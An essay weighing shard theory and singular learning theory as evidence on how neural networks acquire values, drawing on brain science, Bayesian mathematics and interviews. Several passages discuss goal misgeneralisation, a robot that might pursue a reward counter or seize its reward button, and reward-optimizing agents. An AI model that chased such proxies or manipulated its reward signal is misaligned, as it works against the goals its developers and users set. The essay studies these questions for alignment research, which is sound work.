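# Human Analogy and Mathematical Derivation as Evidence About How Neural Networks Form Values

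## What the two theories claim and what would count as evidence

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Part of the difficulty is that a modern neural network gets whatever aims it has from training on data, rather than from engineers writing them in. Two research programmes try to explain how this happens. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, starts from how people come to value things over a lifetime. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over more than two decades, starts from theorems of Bayesian statistics. The two programmes offer different kinds of evidence, and it is unclear how much either kind can establish about the values of frontier models,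 the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### How a network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. The parameters fix which output the network gives for each input. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data, and then lower that number by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD takes a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers it. With w for the parameters, L for the loss on the batch and η for a small step size, the step is

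w → w − η∇L(w).

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes training a large model as running simple updates of this sort for millions of steps, over billions of parameters and trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). The engineers control only a few settings, such as the step size, the architecture and the order of the data.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed examples with trial and error. An agent acts in some environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. The rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes is its policy, and here the policy is the network. In a basic version of the method the update is

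w → w + ηR∇log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. Reward enters only as a multiplier on the step. A large reward makes the preceding action more likely in similar situations. The formula does not put a desire for reward into the network, and it does not rule one out.

Language models go through both kinds of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. In post-training, engineers turn this predictor into an assistant. They may fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs guide the updates. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that these methods,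 and most newer ones like them, work by changing the effective distribution of data the network trains on. Engineers therefore influence what forms inside the network only indirectly.

In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Pope described the result as a large predictive system directed by a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. The order of training matters for any theory of values because a language model has already learned many concepts from text, including the concept of reward, before it receives its first reward.

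### What a value is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define "value" and used "preferences" as a stand-in. A workable definition of a network's value is a lasting disposition to steer behaviour towards some kind of outcome, including in situations unlike those of training. "Lasting" excludes a task that a user sets in a single prompt, and "outcome" excludes habits of style. The definition does not require feelings, consciousness, or a goal written out in the weights.

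Pope told Filan that values show up in people in two ways, and the definition covers both. The first is which plans people think of. Someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though both would get her out. The second is how people rank the plans they have thought of. Either would count in a network if it carried over to new situations.

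Suppose engineers train a simulated robot to tidy a room, with one unit of reward for each piece of litter it drops in a bin. All the litter in the training room happens to be red, and a counter on the wall shows the total reward. At least three policies would earn full reward: seeking litter, seeking red things, or doing whatever makes the counter rise. All three produce the same actions in the training room, so engineers can't distinguish them by their scores there. In a new room with blue litter, a red toy and a counter within reach, the litter-seeker would clear up the litter, the red-seeker would bin the toy, and the counter-seeker would go to the counter. When a network competently pursues the wrong goal in this way, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. They have produced it in real networks, including one that solves mazes.

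The robot is an invented example of a general problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call it underspecification, meaning that the training data do not single out one solution, and some of the many parameter settings with low loss solve the problem in qualitatively different ways. According to AISI, infinitely many functions can match the training data while differing elsewhere, and the network's inductive biases determine which one it learns. These biases come from the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and other factors. Shard theory and singular learning theory are, in large part, two accounts of these biases.

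### Shard theory

In 2022, Pope, Turner and colleagues began publishing *Shard Theory*, a sequence of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like those where reinforcement built it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or the joke. After enough such events, the person has a "friendship-shard", which pushes them to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is near. On this account, a person's values are a collection of such influences, and so are the values of a network trained by reinforcement. The LessWrong wiki entry *Shard theory* goes further and describes sophisticated shards as negotiating with one another, which might explain why people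 act against their own better judgement. Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, says the programme aims to explain the systematic relationships between the reinforcement an agent receives and the values it learns, in both people and artificial systems.

On this theory, the tidying robot's values depend on which computations were active in its network when the rewards came. If the robot earned rewards by detecting a red shape and moving towards it, reward strengthened those computations. The robot could easily end up with a pull towards litter and another towards red things, each stronger in some rooms than in others. A pull towards the counter would develop only if computations about the counter had already played a part. Support for the theory comes from an argument that genes cannot write values about learned concepts directly into the brain, so that learning has to build them, and from experiments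 on small maze-solving networks.

Shard theory's definition of a shard doesn't give engineers a way to count the shards in a network or measure how strong each one is, so two people could describe the same robot as having one shard or five.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT), by contrast, is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics with assumptions weak enough to hold for neural networks, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet described it to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Classical theory assumes that different parameters always give different behaviour, and that even an infinitesimal change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. Neural networks break both assumptions. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the output unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular.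 In the survey *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), Watanabe notes that any model with hidden variables or a layered structure is singular, and treats the classical theory as a very special case of the singular one.

The theory describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises those probabilities as data come in, producing a distribution called the posterior. Watanabe showed that for large amounts of data the posterior trades accuracy against complexity, which is measured by a geometric property of a solution called its learning coefficient. Outside alignment, Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, derive exact learning coefficients for a family of models that statisticians have long used to find hidden variables behind measured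 ones. The tradeoff matters for alignment because the posterior can favour a simpler, less accurate solution over a more accurate, complex one while data are limited. If "go after red things" is a simpler solution than "go after litter", the posterior may favour it even when it gets a few pieces of blue litter in the training room wrong.

Two gaps separate this result from a claim about a network's values. First, engineers train networks by SGD, not by Bayesian updating, and Murfet told Filan in 2024 that carrying predictions from one to the other was not rigorously justified. Second, and less often discussed, the theorems are about regions of parameter space and a model's predictions there, and none contains the word "value". Someone has to show by other means that one region holds the red-seekers and another the litter-seekers.

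Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others brought SLT to alignment, largely through the research organisation Timaeus. Their working picture is that patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape (the loss viewed as a surface over all parameter settings), the landscape shapes the course of training, and training leaves structure in the network that determines how it behaves. By June 2026 Timaeus had joined researchers from AISI in a larger nonprofit, Resolution. In its launch post, Resolution's founders write that SLT might supply the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence behaviour most, but not the settings, meaning what the behaviour should be.

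The two theories are compatible. A network could acquire context-dependent influences on its behavior from its reinforcement history, as Pope and Turner expect, while a bias toward low complexity determined which influences it acquired.

### Four questions about a network's values

It is easy to slide from evidence on one question about a network's values to a conclusion about another. At least four need separate answers:

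- Which value does the network have? Is the robot after litter, red things or the counter?
- Why did training produce that value? Perhaps red was easier to detect than litter, or perhaps the robot had learned to notice red before it ever reached the bin.
- How will the network act in new situations, such as a room with blue litter, or one with nothing red in it?
- What would a change in training do? Had a tenth of the litter been blue, would the robot have turned out differently, and would it matter whether the blue pieces came early or late?

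An engineer who tries the robot in ten new rooms learns how it acts in those ten, but may still not know why, or what it would do in an eleventh. A theorist might show that training favours simple solutions without knowing which solution this robot has. Alignment work most needs to answer the question about changing the training, because post-training consists of such changes. That question is also far from settled. AISI's list of open problems includes whether complexity estimates taken during training can predict shifts in a model's honesty. It also includes whether researchers can use susceptibilities, which measure how much part of a network responds to a small change in the training distribution, to work out what new data would produce a desired change in behaviour.

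### Kinds of evidence

Shard theory relies mainly on an analogy between people and neural networks. The analogy is only as strong as their similarity in the respects that matter for forming values. Pope thinks they are similar in those respects, and told Filan that the main mechanism of human learning is basically loss minimisation and reward signals. The analogy can suggest why training produces certain values, but it is weaker as a test of the theory, because psychologists already knew the human facts that the theory was framed to fit. SLT's advocates also argue by analogy. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, which needed a scientific understanding before people could prevent its disasters. This comparison is a reason to want a theory of AI, but it isn't evidence that SLT is correct.

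Derivation gives certainty about whatever follows from the premises, and the mathematics behind SLT is becoming better verified. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that AI agents at Resolution took about a week to write a computer-checkable version of the resolution of singularities, a result in algebraic geometry, in roughly 600,000 lines of code. The group has since used it to extend parts of SLT. A checked proof removes doubt about the steps of an argument, but only experiments can show whether SGD behaves like the idealised learner.

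Some of those experiments take measurements at trained weights. Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution that training reached, and track it during training. These estimates can reveal changes that the loss doesn't show. Murfet told Filan that training in language models of about three million parameters divides into four or five stages that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. But the estimate is a single number, and it might be the same for a red-seeker and a litter-seeker.

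Controlled experiments on toy networks come closest to answering all four questions at once. The experimenter knows which goals are consistent with the training, can check all of the network's behaviour, and can change the training and run it again. But toy networks are very different from the systems that people worry about. Experiments on language models study systems more like those, but with much less control. Nobody can list every situation such a model will meet, and its values, if it has them, come from pretraining and several rounds of post-training whose effects are hard to separate.

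## The argument from how people acquire values

The shard theory sequence by Pope and colleagues opens with an essay by Turner and Pope, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. Their starting point is that people are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has watched acquire values, and that most of those values are about things in the world, such as a child, a friend or a garden. Whatever process does this has worked billions of times. Turner and Pope think that anyone who wants to know how a learned system could come to care about something should begin with how people do. The argument has five steps:

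1. People are the one observed case of generally intelligent agents that reliably come to care about things in the world.
2. People acquire most of their values during their lives, in brains that start with little built-in knowledge and learn by prediction and by reinforcement.
3. Neural networks also learn by prediction and by reinforcement.
4. Systems that learn by similar processes form values in similar ways.
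5. Therefore, networks form values in much the way people do.

The conclusion could be about the form of a network's values, meaning that training leaves the network with many influences, each active in some contexts, rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. It could instead be about their content, meaning that a network could come to care about roughly what people care about. The claim about content needs more support, because what people come to value plainly depends on what has rewarded them.

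Pope is hopeful that an AI could share the content of human values as well as their form. In the AXRP interview, Pope argued that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same process that forms human ones, and compared the task to copying a painting. A photograph captures every visible detail but misses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. A second painter copies less exactly but reproduces some of the qualities nobody thought to measure. Pope worries most about the parts of human values that nobody has thought to measure, and so would rather repeat the process that forms values than specify the values directly.

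### What the theory assumes about the brain

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

- Most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts life wired more or less at random.
- The brain learns by self-supervised prediction: it predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts when the prediction is wrong.
- The brain learns by reinforcement, using simple reward circuits that the genes specify.

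Pope qualified all three claims on the AXRP podcast. He said that genes lay out the brain's regions, but that this layout holds little information about behaviour. Inborn circuits keep the heart beating, probably pull the hand back from pain, and draw an infant's eyes to faces, but they contain no understanding of language. The brain predicts on several timescales at once, from what the eyes will see in the next second to whether the body is about to fall ill. Signals that consistently come before a reward also become rewarding, as when a trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a dog a treat.

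The argument depends most on the assumption about random wiring. This assumption underlies Turner's genome inaccessibility claim, that genes cannot encode values about learned concepts because they do not determine where in the brain those concepts will form.

When Filan asked why anyone should believe this picture, Pope cited a series of fifteen posts by the researcher Steven Byrnes and the success of deep learning, which uses a similar recipe. Filan objected that this success is evidence about the brain only for someone who already thinks the brain and deep learning are alike. Pope agreed and offered separate evidence that they are, which is discussed in the comparison below.

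### From a sip of juice to a plan

The main worked example in Pope and Turner's essay *The Shard Theory of Human Values* is an infant who comes to want juice, though they offer the details as speculation. In the example, the infant's genes build a circuit that produces reward when she is hungry and her taste buds detect sugar. At first she has no picture of the room beyond what she can see. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice, sips, and gets the reward. Her brain then strengthens the computations that led to the reward, a process called credit assignment. After enough repetitions, she reaches by reflex for a pouch in the middle of her view, but she can do nothing about one behind her.

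Meanwhile, by learning to predict, she builds a world model, an internal representation of her surroundings and how they change. One day the model represents juice behind her, and she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex and leads to reward. Credit assignment then also strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her, so her juice-seeking can now be triggered by a belief as well as by the sight of juice.

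Later still, she can imagine a series of actions and predict where it will lead. By then she has a set of influences that juice has built up, called a juice-shard, which affects which plans she adopts. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding, in which the juice-shard favors plans that the world model predicts will end in juice and other shards favor other plans. The sugar reward explains why she wants juice, but she never needs to represent the reward or want it.

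Pope used the same idea to explain why people hide biscuits from themselves. Someone who gave fixed weights to eating Oreos and to being fit would have no reason to hide the packet, since they could weigh the two whenever they saw it. Hiding it makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a desire that is otherwise inactive, and if the values active at calmer moments lead the person to avoid seeing one. Economists explain the same behaviour with preferences that change as a temptation gets closer, so the example is consistent with shard theory but doesn't favour it over the alternatives.

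### What reward does to a network

Turner made the corresponding argument about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Turner thinks reinforcement learning generally won't produce such agents, though many people expect it to once the agents are clever enough. Turner's reason is that reward only scales the updates to the agent's weights. To avoid the overtones of pleasure, Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater".

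Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network processes information about trash, cans and the position of its arm. Each press updates the network, making trash-collecting more likely in similar situations. Later, the robot learns that the button triggers these updates. Turner questions whether it would then seize the button, since no past update has strengthened decisions made for the sake of being updated. A robot that cares about clearing trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead.

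One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as red things in the tidying robot's case. Evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. This shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that want it, but not how often training would produce a reward optimizer anyway.

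A more technical objection comes from convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. One of these algorithms, value iteration, estimates the value of every possible state by passing value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would reach the agent's current state, and the agent would go and get it. Turner answers that the conditions of these theorems fail in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

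Turner states several limits of the essay, which deals with model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly and do not search a model of the world for rewarding actions. A question on the forum LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, contrasts Turner's view with that of the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that plan by searching for whatever they predict will earn the most reward. People also plan with a model of the world, at least some of the time, so the human case is evidence about a kind of learner that Turner's argument about mechanism does not strictly cover.

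Turner also corrected the essay in November 2022. The original version claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, as in the juice story, but Turner now says this is not true of policy gradient methods in general. Instead, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The update may do this by strengthening the computation that produced the action or by weakening one that opposed it, so an account of what an infant was thinking when she got her juice does not apply directly to gradient descent.

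Turner also concedes that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and guesses in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This is in tension with the argument's first premise. Turner acknowledges not having tried to analyse what happens when the network is already a pretrained language model. Such a network has the concept of reward, so it might already do reward-directed reasoning that the first updates could strengthen.

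### What makes an argument from analogy strong

Premise 4, that similar processes form values in similar ways, makes this an argument from analogy. Paul Bartha describes the general pattern in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A source system and a target system are alike in some known respects, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. Here people are the source and networks are the target.

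Counting similarities is a bad way to judge an argument by analogy. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared rules give no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical inference has no universal formal schema, so there is no formula to use instead.

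Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book on analogy in science is still a standard reference, proposed conditions that depend on the subject matter. In the source, the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. The target must also not turn out to lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. Hesse considered that analogy unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

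Bartha thinks that Hesse's account is broadly right but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and inferred that metal points would also attract lightning. Franklin had correlations and no known cause, yet the inference was reasonable. Under Bartha's own model, an analogy needs a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. Bartha also distinguishes between making a hypothesis probable to some degree and showing only that it deserves a test, such as the experiment Franklin called for at the end of his list.

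### Brains and language models compared

By these standards, the argument depends on which features of human learning shape human values and whether language models share those features.

| Feature | People | Language models | Why it might matter for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they predict | All the senses, and the state of the body | The next token of text | Prediction supplies the concepts that values are about |
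| When reward comes | From birth, alongside prediction | Mostly after pretraining | It determines which concepts exist when reward arrives |
| Where reward comes from | Inborn circuits for food, pain and so on, and whatever becomes associated with them | Ratings by people or other models, and automatic checks | On shard theory, reward builds the values |
| How learning changes the system | Changes at synapses, by rules that are only partly understood | Gradient descent on all the weights | It affects which computations grow stronger |
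| Experience | One body and one life among other people | Text by a great many people, then many separate tasks | It determines the contexts in which values form |

Pope's most direct evidence for the similarity comes from brain recordings. Researchers have recorded activity in the brain's language areas while people took in text, then run the same text through a language model. A simple linear map from the model's internal activity predicts the recordings far better than one from an untrained network. In some studies, Pope said, the prediction was as good as the noise in the recordings allowed. In another, the match was closer when the model was trained to predict several tokens ahead. These results suggest that brains and language models represent language in similar ways. But two people can understand a sentence about a stranger's suffering in the same way and care about it very differently,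 so the results do not establish the connection between representations and values that Bartha asks for.

Pope also argued that the two kinds of learning favour similar solutions because both are noisy, and noise pushes a learner towards settings where small changes do little harm. Pope believed that brains are noisy but did not know what observations had led people to think so. Drawing on singular learning theory, Pope further argued that the data largely determine which solutions learning favours, in both brains and networks. Filan pointed out that this seems to count against the analogy, since people and language models learn from very different data.

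In reply, Pope said that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, even though they learn from very different sensory input. People who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else. Evolution probably did not tune human learning for either case. This is some of the best evidence in the interview, because a suspected cause differs between the groups and we can check whether the outcome differs too. But a blind child has the same reward circuits as other children, and still grows up with parents and language. The evidence therefore shows that human values survive the loss of a sense, but not what would happen with a different source of reward.

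The most serious difference between humans and neural networks is the source of reward. If reward builds values, as shard theory holds, a different reward should build different values. The billions of human cases are less help here than their number suggests, because people's inborn reward circuits vary much less than their upbringings, and nobody has a full description of those circuits. Some people grow up in ordinary families and still care little about others, which suggests that the inborn part matters.

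Inborn circuits can also direct behaviour in ways that past reward does not explain. Pope describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although it had only ever given them an unpleasant taste. Pope follows Byrnes in thinking that the rats had learned to predict the taste of salt, and that an inborn circuit then made them want whatever predicted it. Pope sees a parallel in language models, where a control token can switch the model from one learned kind of behaviour to another. But engineers have to build such switches on purpose, and reinforcement from human ratings supplies nothing like a bodily need that can suddenly make an unpleasant thing attractive.

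The difference in timing may be easier to remove. Pope pointed to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which labelled the pretraining text by how good or bad it was, so that the model learned about good and bad behaviour while it was still learning to predict.

None of these differences rules out context-dependent values in networks, because contexts and rewards vary in both kinds of learning. The analogy makes the claim about form plausible enough to test. It supports the claim about content much less, because the rewards that build values are what differ most between people and language models.

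### Whether "shard" adds anything to "neural network"

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the idea of shards adds much predictive power, even to the claim about form. Roger compared Pope and Turner's picture to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. One part of such a system encodes the situation, another chooses actions, and a third, the value head, learns from occasional rewards how good a situation is. Shard theory seems to replace the value head with a collection of shards. But the value head is a neural network, and neural networks often learn things that depend on context. Roger could not see what further predictions follow from saying that it is made of shards.

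Pope and Turner tried to show that their theory rules something out. Nobody's reward circuits respond to tall sunflowers, so people should not have a shard that makes them timid around sunflowers, and they don't. The example is weak because, if many people did fear sunflowers, a shard theorist could have attributed the fear to bees or to being small among tall plants. On AXRP, Pope accepted that most of the theory's successes are explanations of things people already knew. Pope also declined to say whether a single shard can both suggest plans and rank them, since there is no evidence to decide it.

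Pope did make one forecast, that useful AI systems will not pursue roughly the same thing in every context. Pope's example was a language model that researchers had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment. It steered every conversation towards a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding. But this example also shows that reinforcement can produce a network that pursues roughly the same thing in every context, so the forecast depends on developers not wanting such a model rather than on any claim about shards.

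A better reply to Roger restates the theory as a claim about what is inside the network. In this version, shards are loosely coupled circuits, each of which produces some behaviour that earned reward in the past. A circuit is more active when the current situation is more like the ones in which it earned reward, and the circuits compete to determine the action. This claim could be false. Training might instead produce one big circuit, in which every reward slightly changes the probability of every action. Or the network might first classify the situation and then take the one action that suits it, with no competition between behaviours.

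Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by interfering with a network. If shards are separate circuits, disabling the juice shard should remove the pull towards juice and leave the pull towards toys mostly intact. If they are parts of one big circuit, the same damage would affect many behaviours. Evidence from other kinds of network is mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, detectors for curves feed detectors for fur, which feed detectors for dogs, and all of them are tightly interconnected. In language models, researchers have found more separable circuits, including one that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Neither result comes from a network that learned by reinforcement to pursue something, so Turner and colleagues went on to look inside one that solves mazes.

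### Reflection and culture

In the juice story, values form from the bottom up, one reward at a time. Human values also change from the top down, when people think about their principles or adopt principles from other people. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, a 2024 post by ErisApprentice on the AI Alignment Forum, compares shard theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits conditioning well. But ErisApprentice argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local than the theory implies.

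Filan, who is vegan, gave the example of turning down meat for moral reasons and not because of its taste. Pope, who had just said that philosophical reflection rarely affects food preferences, answered that Filan was unusual, and suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend a moral principle from people to animals. Pope added that a thought can be the context that activates a shard. Someone who notices that they are thinking rudely may feel a pull to stop, and the brain can reward or discourage thoughts that never lead to visible action. This lets shard theory account for reflection, but it also weakens the theory, because if any thought can be a context and any learned standard can act as a reward, it is hard to name a human value that the theory couldn't explain.

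Culture raises a different problem, because it affects what people do as well as what they value. *Alignment is social*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems in the way they constrain people. A shard theorist can reply that praise and blame work by triggering reinforcement, which makes society one more source of reward. That may well be true of how children learn, but courts, contracts and reputations also restrain adults whose values are already settled. An accountant who has never stolen may be honest, or may just expect an audit. Institutions therefore produce some of the good conduct that makes human value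 learning look successful, and training a network in the way people learn would not reproduce that conduct.

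## Whether genes can encode values directly

If genes could directly encode a fear of death or a concern for family, human values would depend less on learning than shard theory claims. They would also be weaker evidence about how neural networks form values, since networks have no genes. In July 2022, Turner published the argument for the genome inaccessibility claim, which says that genes cannot encode such values directly.

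### Turner's argument

Turner starts from a machine. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, and plan to give it a function that reads its world model and counts the trees there. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree much like ours. But before training, nobody knows which part of the network will hold that concept or how the network will encode it, so nobody can write the function in advance. Turner thinks the same problem arises for genes and brains:

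1. People learn their concepts, including the concept of death, as part of a world model that is probably in the cortex.
2. The cortex probably starts life with random local wiring, so nothing fixes in advance which neurons will come to represent death. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. To make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise.
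4. Building that circuit would require either a known location for the concept or a search of the brain after it has learned, and genes provide neither.
5. Therefore, any fear of death must come about in some other way.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, infidelity, status and power, and to biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with a failing project because of what one has already spent). The reasoning doesn't apply to raw sensory signals, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger reward. Turner concludes that genes specify the brain's layout, its learning systems and some fairly simple reward circuits, and that most values develop from these.

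Shard theory uses evidence about brains to draw conclusions about networks, but Turner supports this premise about brains with evidence from networks. The reasoning isn't circular, because neuroscientists can check whether concepts have predictable locations in the brain without looking at networks. But someone who doubts that brains and networks are alike has less reason to accept the premise. The comparison is also uneven, because engineers had spent only a few years looking for concepts in networks, whereas natural selection has worked on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. Turner grants that evolution had many tries, but points out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan.

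According to Turner, at least one of the following must be true:

- Locating learned concepts is a problem that AI developers can solve, and evolution solved it.
- Evolution solved it in a way that AI developers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot directly address most of the thoughts and concepts that we would like to explain.

Turner thinks genes probably cannot access learned concepts directly. Turner's probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events rose from 4% to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, then fell to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate. Daniel Lehrman replied that it grew out of movements the chick had already made inside the egg. Lehrman's reply is a good reason not to treat "innate" as an explanation, but it has little bearing on Turner's claim,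 since pecking does not depend on a learned concept.

A more relevant argument counts against a circuit that relies on position to pick up the concept of a person. Such a circuit would work only if concepts formed in roughly the same positions relative to one another in everyone. Turner argues that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so their circuit would be in the wrong place. They would then care less about others, but they don't. As Turner acknowledges, this doesn't rule out a circuit that finds the concept by other means.

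### What "directly" means

On a strong reading of the claim, genes cannot make a person value or fear a particular learned concept. On a weak reading, they can, but only through crude reward signals, such as sugar on the tongue, that tend to accompany the thing itself. Turner's wording often suggests the strong reading, but in replies to readers Turner accepted that some very complicated set of genes could in principle access the concept of death, though Turner thought this unlikely. Pope added that the two were not arguing for an extreme blank-slate view. They wanted to know how genes influence values at all, because AI developers might copy the method.

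Pope wrote that genes have to use roundabout methods, but one reader complained that someone else might call the same methods direct. Another proposed asking a measurable question instead. Let a person's brain be b = f(g, e), where g is their genes and e their environment, and let h(b) be some property of it, such as how much they fear death. The question is whether g or e carries more information about h(b). The answer would show how much genes affect h(b) but not how they affect it, which is what Pope and Turner want to know.

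A third reader suggested looking for a gene whose only visible effect is on how its carriers think about one thing, such as seeking power. Such a gene would be good evidence that genes can finely control a learned concept, even if only indirectly. Showing that it had no other effects would be difficult.

### Finding a concept without its address

One critic argued that genes could identify a concept by examples. A genome could store ten compressed pictures of trees, and once the brain had matured, some mechanism could present them and select whichever neuron responded most strongly. The critic didn't think this happens, but used it to show that a concept can be found without knowing its location beforehand. Genes might identify death similarly, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner answered that many of these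 descriptions rely on other learned concepts, which raise the same problem. Another defender of Turner's position noted that children often have to hear from adults that death is bad, and that people have reason to avoid death anyway because it would keep them from pursuing anything else they care about.

Turner's reply does not apply to correlated cues that come directly from the senses. Genes could build a face detector and a mechanism that stores the face a child sees most often in early life, usually a parent's. Turner agreed that genes could do this but doubted that it would locate the concept of family in the child's world model.

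Steven Byrnes has worked out in more detail how such a cue could become attached to a concept. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. Some of these circuits produce behaviour on their own, such as making a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead. Others send rewards and other training signals to the learning part.

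Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't say which neurons will represent a learned concept. Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, uses baby geese to show a way round this. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to some prominent object, normally its mother, and then follows it around. Byrnes proposes that a simple detector in the steering part responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that its signal trains a predictor in the learning part. With c for the current activity of the learned world model, p for the predictor's output, θ for its adjustable settings and s for the detector's signal, the training amounts to

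θ → θ + α(s − p)∇p(c),

where α is the learning rate. After the critical period α falls to zero, and the predictor goes on responding to whatever the gosling saw. Its output travels to the steering part along a path that genes fix, where it can trigger reward for staying near that object. Genes therefore need to settle where the training signal enters and where the prediction comes out, but not which neurons in between will represent the mother.

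If this is right, the strong reading of Turner's claim is false. The weak reading is also too narrow, because the detector's signal trains a prediction rather than acting as a reward, and that prediction can then control reward, fear or anything else the steering part governs. The known failures of imprinting fit the proposal well. Goslings that hatch away from their mothers will follow boots and boxes, as we would expect if genes supplied only a rough cue. Byrnes calls the sketch plausible rather than established, and says he has not read deeply in the research on imprinting.

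It is less clear whether the method could reach abstract concepts. In *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (2026), Byrnes tries to extend it to compassion, spite and the sense of justice. One example is a predictor that learns to make a person cringe when someone punches them in the stomach. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons as "my stomach is getting punched", so watching a fight produces a weak cringe signal. A circuit in the steering part could use that signal as information about how the other person feels, and produce sympathy or pleasure at their pain, depending on how much the observer likes them. Byrnes treats the inborn detectors and the predictors as firmly established, but his accounts of specific social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best.

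Another of Turner's critics thought that the body already links genes to learned concepts. Evolution built circuits for hunger, threat and mating long before the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the state of the body. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon therefore sets off the older fear response without any need to search for the concept. Turner conceded that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. Byrnes's account of compassion is one attempt at an answer, but it is only a hypothesis about how the brain could work.

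### Innate circuits in real brains

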